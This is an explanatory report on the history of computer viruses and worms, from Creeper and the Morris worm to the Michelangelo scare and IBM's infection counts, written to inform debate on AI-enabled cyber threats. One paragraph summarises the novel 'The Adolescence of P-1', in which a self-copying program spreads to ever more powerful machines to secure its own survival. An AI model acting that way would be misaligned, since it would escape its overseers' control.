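# What the history of computer viruses and worms says about AI-enabled cyber threats

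## What are viruses and worms, and what makes a threat scenario cinematic?

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves and spread from one computer to another. They are types of malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's machines. Past viruses and worms have ranged from harmless pranks and runaway experiments to a few very costly attacks. This history matters again because AI systems can now find flaws in real software and write the code to attack them, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. People who disagree about how much harm will follow often cite old viruses and worms as evidence.

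### The vocabulary

A virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or disks, and it spreads when people run or share them. Suppose a receptionist at a dental practice brings in a free label-printing program from home on a memory stick, and a virus has attached itself to that program. Running the program also runs the virus, which writes itself into other programs on the same computer. The practice's twelve computers share a network and run the same operating system, but the virus gets no further until a colleague borrows one of the infected programs and runs it.

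Now suppose the file-sharing code in the office computers' operating system has a mistake that lets someone take control of a machine by sending it a malformed message. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. A router that still has its factory password, for example, is vulnerable even if its software is perfect. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks that require different skills, which matters when assessing what an AI system can do.

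A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. A worm carrying the file-sharing exploit could enter the practice through one laptop and reach the other eleven computers without any user action. Some worms do need a user to act. Halstead and Righetti note that many early worms arrived as email attachments and mailed themselves to the victim's contacts once the victim opened the attachment.

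So far nothing has happened to the patients' records. Whether they are harmed depends on the payload, the part of malware that does the intended harm, as distinct from the part that spreads it. One payload might encrypt the records and display a ransom demand. Another might leave the files alone and add the twelve computers to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one attacker controls and can use to send spam or swamp a website with traffic.

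The remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The manufacturer needs time to write one, and more time passes before someone at the practice installs it. A vulnerability that the manufacturer does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and it has no patch.

The line between viruses and worms has never been entirely clear. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that needs a host program and does nothing until someone runs that host. Spafford was defending the name "worm" for the Morris worm of 1988, which the press was calling a virus. Bellovin (1992), in an online discussion post titled *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, saw no essential difference, since a virus inhabits a program, a worm inhabits a computer, and they otherwise behave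 much alike. Spafford's distinction is more useful for judging threats, because a program that spreads without human help can move as fast as the network allows, rather than at the pace at which people pass it along.

### Spread, payload and recovery

Popular accounts often confuse how far malware spreads, what it does on arrival, and how long victims take to recover, but these vary independently. A medical practice loses an afternoon to a worm that displays a joke on all twelve of its computers, while a virus that reaches only one could close the practice for weeks if that computer holds the sole copy of the patient records.

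Real cases vary just as widely in how they spread and what harm they do. *We're Going Viral* (Smith, 2015), a popular history of virus scares, lists both Creeper and CIH. Creeper, an early experiment in self-copying, displayed a taunting message and did no harm. CIH, a 1998 virus that spread on CDs of infected programs rather than by email, could erase a hard drive and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in software a computer needs to start. The Melissa worm of 1999 left the data on infected machines alone but generated so much traffic that it shut networks down.

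Halstead and Righetti expect worms like Melissa to do less lasting damage than worms that wipe or encrypt data, because recovery is probably quicker and easier. They put Storm Worm in a third category because it did no direct damage to the machines it infected. Its operators used those machines as a botnet against anti-spam websites and security companies. The number of infected machines is therefore a poor guide to damage without a description of the payload and some idea of the victims' backups.

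### Cinematic and realistic scenarios

A cinematic scenario is a vivid, sudden and total disaster story whose probability nobody has estimated from evidence. In the dental version, a single attacker, either a lone genius or a machine that has turned on its makers, releases a program at midnight, and by breakfast every practice, bank and power station in the country has shut down. Nobody tries to stop it, even by unplugging a cable or issuing a patch.

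A realistic scenario for the same practice is less dramatic and has more parts. The manufacturer patched the file-sharing flaw two months ago, but the practice never installed the update. A criminal group wants ransom money but must spend time and money on the attack, so it weighs a dentist against richer targets. When the screens lock, the receptionist switches to a paper diary while a contractor disconnects the network and restores last Friday's backup. Other practices hear the news and install the patch. An analyst can investigate the known weakness, the motive, the attacker's time and money, and the defenders' response, and try to quantify each. Such responses do happen. According to Spafford, programmers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps for halting the Morris worm less than twelve hours after its discovery.

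"Cinematic" describes the state of the evidence for a threat scenario, not whether the scenario is possible. The term is closely related to the security writer Bruce Schneier's "movie-plot threat". A scenario that nobody has checked may turn out to be likely, and a dull scenario still needs evidence to be believable.

### Fiction before fact

Viruses and worms appeared in novels before most people had used a computer, and the novels combined workable mechanisms with catastrophic outcomes. In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), a character describes a program named VIRUS that dials telephone numbers at random until another computer answers, copies itself across, and erases itself from the first machine. The program's author also sells a cure called VACCINE. Then a bad connection garbles one copy, which loses the instruction to erase itself. Each infected machine stays infected while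 it infects others, until "every phone-link computer in the world would be infected", in the passage Bellovin transcribed from the original edition.

Gregory Benford used the idea before Gerrold did. Juan Tapiador, in 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022), found the same random dialling and the same two program names in Benford's 1970 story "The Scarred Man", whose villains infect computers and then charge for curing them. Benford recalled trying out a self-spreading program at a laboratory in Livermore, California, around 1969. Gerrold recalled hearing the idea from a programmer, as a joke, in the summer of 1968. The novelists therefore wrote about the idea before the public knew of it, but programmers may have had it first.

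Gerrold's demonstrable legacy is the word "virus" in its computing sense. The Oxford English Dictionary's first citation for that sense is his novel *When HARLIE Was One*, according to *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, a post on a linguists' mailing list. The novel's influence on research is doubtful. Spafford records that Fred Cohen, the first researcher to define the term formally, credited it to his adviser, L. Adleman.

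John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had a better-documented effect. Its hero, a fugitive from a government education programme, releases a "tapeworm" that publishes the government's secrets and that nobody can kill without destroying the network. Shoch and Hupp (1982) took the name for their own experiments from Brunner. Their paper, *The "Worm" Programs*, opens with a passage from the book but describes Brunner's version as "quite beyond our current capabilities". Their worms were benign programs that looked for idle machines among the hundred or so on the local network and ran useful computations on them. Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Stewart (2019) recalls in *Happy birthday Morris worm* that Brunner visited the center at some point.

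One night a small worm went wrong. In the morning the researchers found dozens of crashed machines, some behind locked doors, and whenever they restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp wrote that one began to imagine "a scene straight out of Brunner's novel". They had built in a stop command out of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. When they sent it, every worm halted, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. They guessed that a copy of the worm had been corrupted in transit, which is nearly the accident Gerrold described. The event ended differently from the novels because the researchers had prepared for it. They also wrote a monitoring program that could shut down any worm that grew past set limits.

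Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) came closer to today's worries about AI. In Tapiador's summary, a student's self-copying program learns how each new system works and moves to machines with more computing power to secure its survival. It ends up sentient and running on nearly every computer in the United States.

In the film *WarGames* (1983), which reached politicians, a teenager has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of other computers. He accidentally connects to the computer at NORAD, the command responsible for North America's air defence, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters had doubted that the military would leave such a line open. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, writes that they asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer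 and had warned about the risks of networked computers in 1967. Ware told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends.

President Reagan watched the film the day after it opened and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like it could happen. A week later the general reported that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of securing government, business and personal computers, and Congress then passed a law to override it. The film prompted Reagan's question, but the general's answer drew on evidence the government already had. Kaplan explains that the official behind the answer knew the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications and that others could do the same to the United States.

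*Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film, quotes Stephanie Schulte's phrase "media panic" for the months when every major American news organisation also asked officials whether the plot could come true. At House hearings that autumn, members watched a clip from the film, which the chairman, Dan Glickman, introduced as "quite realistic". According to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*, the clip showed the boy breaking into his school's computer to change a grade.

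Glickman had a point about that scene. The first witness was a seventeen-year-old member of the 414s, a group of Wisconsin hackers who had entered a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used a password from the manufacturer's manual that nobody at the laboratory had changed, and named the account they created "Joshua", after the access code in the film. But the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that media attention went to hackers while the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access. Ware, who had reassured the screenwriters, testified that in the commercial sector the technical threat was "at present minimal" and the big threat was people inside the system. The subcommittee also complained that there were no reliable statistics on computer abuse, so people had little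 to weigh against a vivid story.

The film's effect on legislation is harder to judge, but it probably hastened a law that was coming anyway. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* both trace the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American anti-hacking law, fairly directly to Reagan's screening. But the 414s were in the news the same year as the screening, and *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos, says the hearings were about them and other computer enthusiasts. Congress had also been examining computer crime for about a decade.

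Both sides of the argument over AI-enabled attacks now draw on this history. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to alarms such as the Michelangelo virus of 1992. Smith describes a media scare about the virus, which then damaged only a few computers on the day. The worst attacks on record support the view that the danger is underrated, and Halstead and Righetti cite two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

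## What did the first viruses and the Morris worm do?

The earliest self-copying programs were experiments or pranks, and few contained anything destructive. When they did harm, it was usually because they copied themselves more often than their authors intended. This happened on a small scale at Xerox, on a larger scale in IBM's internal network in 1987, and across the American research internet with the Morris worm in 1988.

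### Creeper and the Xerox worms

In 1971 Bob Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote a demonstration program named Creeper for the Arpanet, the American research network that grew into the internet. Shoch and Hupp write in their paper on the Xerox worms that Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, move there with its files, and continue. This first version occupied one machine at a time. Ray Tomlinson's later version sometimes copied itself as well as moving, which made it a worm. A companion program, Reaper, then travelled the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

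Programmers put the technique to practical use in an air-traffic simulation, where it let the part handling one block of airspace move to another computer during a run. Shoch and Hupp pieced this history together with help from friends who had worked on the Arpanet, and they warn that it is "probably not complete or fully accurate".

Their own worms, from around 1980, consisted of segments, one per machine, and every segment kept a list of the others. When one stopped responding, the rest looked for an idle machine to replace it by checking the network's addresses in order. An idle machine normally ran a memory test that replied to these checks. The segment then sent a request for the machine to restart with a copy of the worm as its program. The worm could not take over a machine that someone was using, and it contained no code for writing to local disks, so it could not damage a disk that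 a user had left in the drive. Worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, ran an alarm clock that telephoned people, and tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

Shoch and Hupp still considered controlling a worm's growth their biggest problem. A corrupted copy may explain the night their worm got out of control, but a healthy worm could multiply too. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone unplugs the repeater between them. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement. When the repeater is plugged back in, there are two worms instead of one, even though every segment worked correctly.

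### Elk Cloner, Brain and Christmas Tree

Outside the laboratories, viruses first spread on floppy disks that people lent to each other. Around 1982 Rich Skrenta, a fifteen-year-old in Pennsylvania, wrote Elk Cloner for the Apple II home computer as a prank on friends. The Apple II started up from a floppy disk, and if that disk was infected, the virus loaded into memory and copied itself onto each clean disk that somebody inserted. On every fiftieth start it displayed a short poem about itself. It had no destructive payload, though it could overwrite part of a disk that had a non-standard layout.

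In 1986, Brain became the first virus to spread widely among IBM-compatible PCs. Two brothers who ran a computer shop in Lahore, Basit and Amjad Farooq Alvi, wrote it. They said they wanted to catch people making illegal copies of their medical software, and they put their names, address and telephone numbers in the code. Brain spread from disk to disk much as Elk Cloner had, but it reached several continents. It slowed the disk drive and used seven kilobytes of memory.

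The Christmas Tree program of December 1987 spread over networks instead. A student at the technical university in Clausthal, West Germany, wrote it as a greeting for users of IBM mainframes. Anyone who ran it saw a Christmas tree made of text characters, while the program looked up that person's correspondents and sent each of them a copy. It crossed from the European academic network to the American one and then into IBM's internal network, where the copies overloaded the links until staff could clear them out. The program damaged no files, and all the harm came from the traffic, as it did with Melissa in 1999.

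### Cohen's experiments

Unlike these programmers, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California (USC), set out to take measurements. He got the idea in a 1983 class while his teacher, Len Adleman, was describing a malicious program on a shared computer at another university, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. Adleman told WeLiveSecurity (2017), a security company's news site, that he and Cohen knew of no earlier experiments.

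Cohen wanted to know how quickly a virus could take over a computer shared by many users. A program on such a computer runs with the rights of the user who starts it, so a virus can gain rights as it spreads. When an ordinary user runs an infected program, the virus copies itself into other programs that this user can alter. Sooner or later an administrator runs one of those, and the virus gains the administrator's rights, which cover everything on the computer.

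*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that the first virus took eight hours to write. With the administrators' permission, Cohen put it inside a new program that drew diagrams of the computer's files, which he announced on the system's bulletin board. He triggered each infection by hand, gave the virus no payload beyond reporting back, and cleaned the files afterwards. He ran five trials, and even people who knew about the test caught the virus. In every trial the attacker gained all rights on the system in under an hour. The average time was under thirty minutes, and the fastest was under five.

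Five trials on one university computer are a small sample, and the users there were evidently keen to try new software. But the result is hard to dismiss because Cohen deliberately avoided exploiting any programming mistake. The virus spread only by means that the system allowed, so no patch would have stopped it.

A second experiment, in July 1984, showed the same thing on a computer with stricter rules, modelled on those for military secrets. These rules stop secret information from reaching people with less clearance, but they let people with high clearance run programs from those with less, so a virus can still spread upwards. A programmer who had never used that type of machine first infected it after 18 hours of computer time.

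Cohen also measured how much people shared programs on two working systems. A few users accounted for most of the sharing. On the larger system, a virus starting from one of the five most privileged accounts would have reached 160 users on average, within about a minute of their logging in. From an ordinary account, it would have taken ten hours to reach 24. Cohen suggested that administrators use a separate, less powerful account for everyday work, which would take little effort and greatly slow an attack.

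In response to Cohen's results, the administrators of the first system banned all further security experiments, including some that might have improved its protection. He also negotiated for months to run tests on several other systems but did not get permission. Cohen thought the ban would block only legitimate work, since people who meant harm would not ask for permission.

### Why no program can detect every virus

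Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that the obvious defense against viruses, a program that checks other programs for infection, cannot be right every time. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and then constructs a program that the detector classifies incorrectly.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector. Given any program at all, it answers "virus" or "not a virus", and the answer is always correct.
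2. An attacker writes a new program that contains a copy of this detector and runs it on the new program itself.
3. The attacker adds one rule. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
4. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is one. Both answers are wrong, and the perfect detector cannot exist.

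The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Cohen showed that watching what programs do, instead of inspecting their code, does not avoid the problem. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can produce a new version of itself, so it is a virus by Cohen's definition. A behavioural detector would have to distinguish this legitimate copying from harmful copying.

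The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A program that labels everything a virus would catch every virus but be useless. Real detectors accept some errors of both kinds, and the proof does not show how many they must make. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, the computer can refuse to run files that begin that way. The attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the defender must change the detector. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep adapting to each other in this way, with no clear winner.

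### How the Morris worm got in

Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, called the Morris worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. Its author, Robert Tappan Morris, was a first-year graduate student at Cornell and the son of the chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. Spafford, writing before the trial, thought the motive was unknown, but he observed that the worm's code had no mechanism to halt its spread. Shoch and Hupp had built such a mechanism into theirs.

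The worm could infect only two types of computer, both running versions of the Unix operating system derived from one developed at Berkeley. It had four ways in. Two were programming flaws:

- The program that handled email had a testing mode that accepted commands from a stranger where it should have accepted only an address. Many sites had left this mode switched on.
- A program for looking up other users copied incoming text into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. A message that was too long could overwrite neighbouring memory and take control.

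The worm's other two ways in relied on how people ran their machines. Many computers kept lists of other computers whose users could log in without a password, so a worm on a listed computer could log in too. The worm also guessed passwords. It tried the account name, the user's own names, one of these spelled backwards, a list of 432 words, and finally the computer's dictionary. Any user could read the file of scrambled passwords, so the worm could scramble its guesses and compare them with the file without causing any failed logins. Some sites found that this kind of simple guessing broke more than half of their passwords.

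At least one of these weaknesses was already known. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two of the MIT programmers who analyzed the worm, report that several people had told Berkeley about the testing mode during an earlier release of its software. The next release still had it switched on. Morris also did not exploit the weaknesses fully. His attack on the lookup program worked on only one of the two types of computer, and Spafford estimated that a version for the other would have taken a few hours to write.

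### The one-in-seven rule

To keep the worm hidden, Morris had to stop copies from piling up on one machine. He made each new copy check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two would shut down. He worried that defenders could keep the worm out by faking a yes, so he added an exception. According to the court, the worm installed itself anyway every seventh time the reply was yes. Spafford, who worked from the decompiled code, wrote instead that one copy in seven, at random, never checked for others, and he called these copies "immortal".

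On either account, a machine keeps about one extra copy for every seven times the worm reaches it. Morris had badly underestimated how often that would happen. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have been immortal.

Spafford thought the exception was probably the main cause of the overload, but Eichin and Rochlis found other faults in the check. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other often failed to find one another. A copy that was due to shut down kept running until it had compiled its list of targets and made a round of password guesses. On a busy machine the check could run out of time and fail, which let in more copies and made the machine busier still. Morris had also counted on routine restarts, every week or two, to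 clear out old copies, but the worm filled machines within hours.

Reinfection did most of the harm, and it also exposed the worm, because it slowed computers so much that administrators looked for the cause. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites computer experts who thought that a slightly improved version could have altered files for weeks without being detected.

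### Two days in November

Spafford assembled a chronology from mailing lists and private messages, with all times given in US Eastern time. He warned that some of the times may be slightly off because computer clocks differed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 Nov, about 17:00 | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell |
| about 18:00 | It reaches a machine at MIT |
| 18:30 | An infected machine in Pittsburgh infects one at RAND |
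| 21:00 | Staff at Stanford discover the worm |
| 22:04 | It reaches Berkeley, where two programmers soon notice an unusual load |
| 23:40 | Berkeley researchers identify two of its ways in |
| 23:49 | It reaches the University of Utah, where the load passes ten times the usual maximum within an hour or so |
| 3 Nov, 00:21 | Princeton's main computer crashes |
| 02:38 | A message reading "We are under attack" goes to a mailing list |
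| 05:54 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a patch for the mail program |
| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the Arpanet and the military's Milnet |
| 14:50 | Purdue staff find that machines with the mail patch have caught the worm again |
| 21:20 | Purdue staff confirm a simple way to block infection |
| 4 Nov, 05:00 | Programmers at MIT finish decompiling the worm |
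| 17:20 | Bostic posts the final set of patches |

The worm's starting point is uncertain. The court found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. Eichin and Rochlis cite mail logs from Cornell that show someone testing the attack on the mail program from 19 October.

With nobody in charge, programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere organized the response among themselves, by telephone and over the network that the worm was clogging. Their best early measures worked without a full understanding of the attack. The worm had to assemble itself on each new machine with that machine's own compiler, so Bostic advised administrators to rename the compiler, which stopped the worm however it had got in. In a simpler method from Purdue, administrators blocked one of the worm's temporary files by creating a directory with the same name.

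Information about the worm spread more slowly than the worm itself. When Morris realised what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 in the morning with three correct steps for stopping the spread. The message was stuck for twenty hours at a relay that was offline for most of the crisis, and took another six to reach MIT. A Berkeley programmer worked out how the worm attacked the lookup program soon after eight that morning, but the colleagues he emailed did not read his message for more than twelve hours.

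Sites caused some of these delays themselves. Disconnecting from the network completely kept the worm out, but many sites switched off only their mail, which blocked the patches and left the worm's other routes open. Other sites that relied on them to pass along mail missed warnings too. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, and note that MIT and Berkeley could work together because neither ever disconnected. Spafford similarly thought that restricting communication or encouraging incompatible software would do less to stop a determined attacker than to reduce the number of people able to respond.

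The MIT and Berkeley teams published explanations of how the worm worked but kept the code they had reconstructed private. They reasoned that writing a new worm from a description took skill, but anyone could add a destructive line or two to working code and release it again before sites had installed the patches.

### Where "6,000 machines" came from

Histories of the Morris worm commonly say that it infected 6,000 machines, or 10 percent of the internet. That number began on the evening of 3 November, when two officials told a television crew at MIT that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the university's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were present, write that the 10 percent "was a pure guess, but seemed reasonable at the time". Reporters applied the percentage to all 60,000 computers. Some explained how they had reached 6,000, and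 others wrote only that the worm had hit at least that many.

The calculation is weak because nobody had counted the infected machines at MIT and because other sites had different proportions of vulnerable computers. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines in one of its centres and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. At the University of Pennsylvania, none of the machines the worm attacked were susceptible.

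GAO found that nobody had made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It reported a rival estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 from a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network. Spafford's figure of less than 5 percent also implies fewer than 3,000. However, a member of the Stanford community told a mailing list that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, which he put at roughly 2,500. If he was right, Stanford alone would account for nearly all of the Harvard researcher's upper figure. The evidence supports only a rough estimate in the low thousands.

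The worm's cost is even less certain. GAO published a range of $100,000 to $10 million, which came from the same Harvard researcher. The bottom of that range is almost certainly too low, because the losses that two government laboratories estimated for themselves add up to more. GAO lists these as $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore, most of it staff time. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation.

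All these estimates leave out the damage the worm could have done. It destroyed no data and left nothing behind to cause damage later. This was because it carried no destructive payload, not because the defenders stopped it. Eichin and Rochlis recall that several of the reporters who came to MIT "seemed pained that we weren't moments away from World War III". GAO's experts thought that a few changes would have let the worm erase files on every computer it entered. Spafford noticed that it could carry up to twenty files but used only three, which led some people to suspect that Morris had planned a larger version. No one has found evidence of what the other files would have been.

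### The trial and the emergency team

Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but nobody had used it against a self-spreading program. In 1989, GAO doubted that it would apply. The Act punished people who entered certain computers without authorisation and so prevented others from using them, and it was unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing use.

A jury convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cornell had already suspended him for at least a year. On appeal, he first argued that the government should have had to prove he meant to cause a loss, not only that he meant to get into the computers. The Second Circuit disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had attached a mental state to both the entry and the damage, whereas the 1986 version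 attached "intentionally" only to the entry. Second, Morris claimed that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he was allowed to send mail and look up users on the network. The judges answered that he had instead used flaws in the mail and user lookup programs to get into computers where he had no account.

Under the ruling on intent, a person who experimented with a program that spreads could be liable for damage that came entirely from a miscalculation. That version of the law required them to have intended to break into other people's computers, but not to cause damage.

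The other lasting result was the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. At a meeting on 8 November, researchers and officials had concluded that the worm was stopped so quickly because Unix experts happened to know each other, and had recommended a permanent crisis centre. GAO dates the team's creation to mid-November, but Spafford says that a separate break-in on 29 November, so soon after the worm, prompted DARPA to act. The centre began with five people and more than a hundred specialists on call. It coordinated emergency responses, collected information about vulnerabilities and patches, and promoted better security. It could recommend patches but could not require anyone to install them.

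Later in November and in December, intruders entered several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program, although Berkeley had sent out a patch for it in October. The research company Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore had patched the machines that ran Berkeley's software but was still waiting for another manufacturer to supply a patch for the rest. Users told GAO that more than a month after the worm appeared, several manufacturers had still not supplied patches for the two programming flaws it had used.

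## Why did so many predicted virus disasters not happen?

In the twenty years after the Morris worm, security companies, consultants and officials predicted several disasters that never came. Some of the threats were made up. Others were real programs, but the forecasters had guessed how far the programs had spread or what their operators would do with them. By 1992, measurements at IBM showed that most viruses spread slowly or died out, and a simple model of epidemics explains much of this. But that explanation depended on people passing floppy disks by hand, so it was no longer reassuring once computers were networked.

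### Warnings about viruses that did not exist

In October 1988, a few weeks before the Morris worm, someone posted a false virus warning on electronic bulletin boards, the message services that people dialled into by modem. The poster used the name Mike RoChenle, a pun on IBM's Micro Channel hardware design. He claimed that the virus travelled on a hidden signal inside 2,400-baud modems and advised people to go back to the slower 1,200-baud setting. Nobody identified him, though some people guessed that he wanted others to slow down and leave more capacity for him. David Kalat retold the story in a 2021 column for the consultancy BRG.

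Many people believed the warning and passed it on to protect their friends, while others recognized the hoax and shared it to mock it. It therefore spread much as the Christmas Tree program had, except that people did the copying.

A parody signed "Robert Morris III" followed in November. It told readers to avoid mains power, batteries, running water, fire, clothing and the wheel. Kalat credits it to Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote the Morris worm, but offers no evidence beyond the name. It was most likely a joke by a stranger who borrowed a famous name. Anyone could type any name on a bulletin board, Morris was not a "III", and he had good reason to keep quiet because newspapers had already named him. Later copies of the parody are dated 31 November and report an outbreak in "West Dakota".

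The best-known hoax of the 1990s, Good Times, appeared in 1994 and warned that opening an email with those words in the subject line would wipe the hard drive. The warning was false, because reading a plain text message could not run a program at that time, but few recipients knew enough to check. Kalat notes that such hoaxes still did some harm, because frightened people deleted files and unplugged parts of their computers.

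### Michelangelo, 6 March 1992

Michelangelo was a real virus with a destructive payload. It spread on floppy disks, infecting computers that started up with an infected disk in the drive. If an infected computer started up on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that the virus was first found in New Zealand in early 1991, and that an analyst named it after noticing that 6 March was the artist's birthday.

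There was some reason for concern about the Michelangelo virus. In January 1992, news agencies reported that the manufacturer Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected computers. A software company then admitted sending out about 900 infected disks, and in March Intel stopped shipping a network program after finding the virus in 839 packages. These cases showed that the virus was spreading, but they weren't enough to estimate how many computers had it worldwide.

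Forecasters produced worldwide estimates anyway. Readers can follow them in *Michelangelo fiasco* (1992), a timeline that Rob Rosenberger, a critic of virus scares, compiled from news reports within days of the event.

| Date in 1992 | Forecaster | Position | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | John McAfee | Head of the largest seller of antivirus software | 5 million worldwide |
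| 21 February | Tori Case | Product manager at a competing antivirus company | Up to 5 million, with 500,000 in the US |
| 2 March | John McAfee | As above | Over 1 million |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein | Virus researcher at the University of Hamburg | Half a million in Germany and a quarter of all PCs in the US |

McAfee's own data did not support the figure of five million infected machines. In January he had said that Michelangelo accounted for about 6,000 infection reports in the previous year, each from a site that might have one infected machine or a hundred. Even at a hundred machines per site, the total would be 600,000. Many infections must have gone unreported, but nobody had measured how many. A student history from Stanford gives McAfee's forecast as a range from 50,000 to five million. If that is correct, reporters quoted only the top of the range.

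News reports then began to repeat the number without naming its source. By 2 March, the Associated Press had reported that the virus "lies dormant in an estimated 5 million" PCs, and television presenters read out a similar sentence as fact. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who had helped to start the coverage by telephoning reporters, conceded to the *Washington Post* that he partly hoped to attract business, and said it had brought him one client.

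Commercial interest explains only some of this. Brunnstein, an academic, gave the highest estimate, equivalent to about 15 million computers in the US alone. Peter Tippett, who chaired another antivirus company and also stood to gain from the scare, told the Associated Press that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus.

On 6 March, AT&T reported that Michelangelo had erased data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee now estimated that the virus had hit at least 10,000 computers worldwide, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* puts its spread at a few thousand. Nobody counted the affected computers, and White and colleagues recall that in most places it was hard to find even one verified case of lost data. By all of these accounts, the damage was a tiny fraction of what had been forecast.

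### What IBM counted

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, were counting infections while others were guessing. They presented their results at a conference the week after Michelangelo's date. Their paper, *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, explains that they followed a fixed population of several hundred thousand office PCs whose users ran antivirus software and reported infections to a central office. They counted an "incident" each time a virus entered an organisation from outside, and separately recorded how many PCs it reached before staff removed it.

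In the last quarter of 1991, about one PC in a thousand caught a virus from outside. The average incident that year involved 1.6 PCs, compared with 3.4 when the companies were first introducing precautions. IBM had collected more than 700 different viruses, but only 15 to 20 percent had ever appeared on the monitored machines. By 1995, White and colleagues still found about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter.

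These were well-run corporate offices, so homes and universities probably had more trouble. But IBM sold antivirus software and had no commercial reason to play the problem down. A survey by Dataquest, a market research company, provides a partial outside check. It covered organisations with about 618,000 PCs in total. Kephart and White converted its figures for the third quarter of 1991 into their own units and got 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs, close to the 0.90 they had measured. They warned that the match might be a coincidence, because the two populations differed.

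The *New York Times* had already misreported the same survey. Dataquest found that 63 percent of organisations had met at least one virus, but the newspaper presented this as the share of 600,000 computer users. Kephart and White thought that this kind of misreading made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was. They used Dataquest's data for 1990 to show that a high percentage of affected organisations mostly meant that the organisations were large. The data implied 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs over the year. At that rate, an organisation with 100 PCs had a 4 percent chance of at least one incident, one with 1,000 PCs had a 34 percent chance, and one with 10,000 was almost certain to have one.

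Kephart and White also examined growth forecasts. Tippett had argued that every virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about a fifth of all computers, and his company and Dataquest both published doubling times for the virus problem. These grew longer, from 1.8 months for the year to June 1990, to four or five months for the first three quarters of 1990, to twelve months for 1991. An exponential curve fitted to those three quarters of 1990 predicted nine times as many incidents by the end of 1991. The actual increase was two and a half times, which a straight line would have predicted better.

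### How an outbreak dies out

Kephart and White based their explanation on the mathematics of disease, which their 1991 paper was the first to apply to computer viruses, according to *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses*, a Stanford student project. In their model, every computer is either infected or clean. An infected computer passes the virus to each of its contacts at an average rate called the infection rate. People notice and remove the virus at another average rate, called the cure rate, and the computer can then catch it again.

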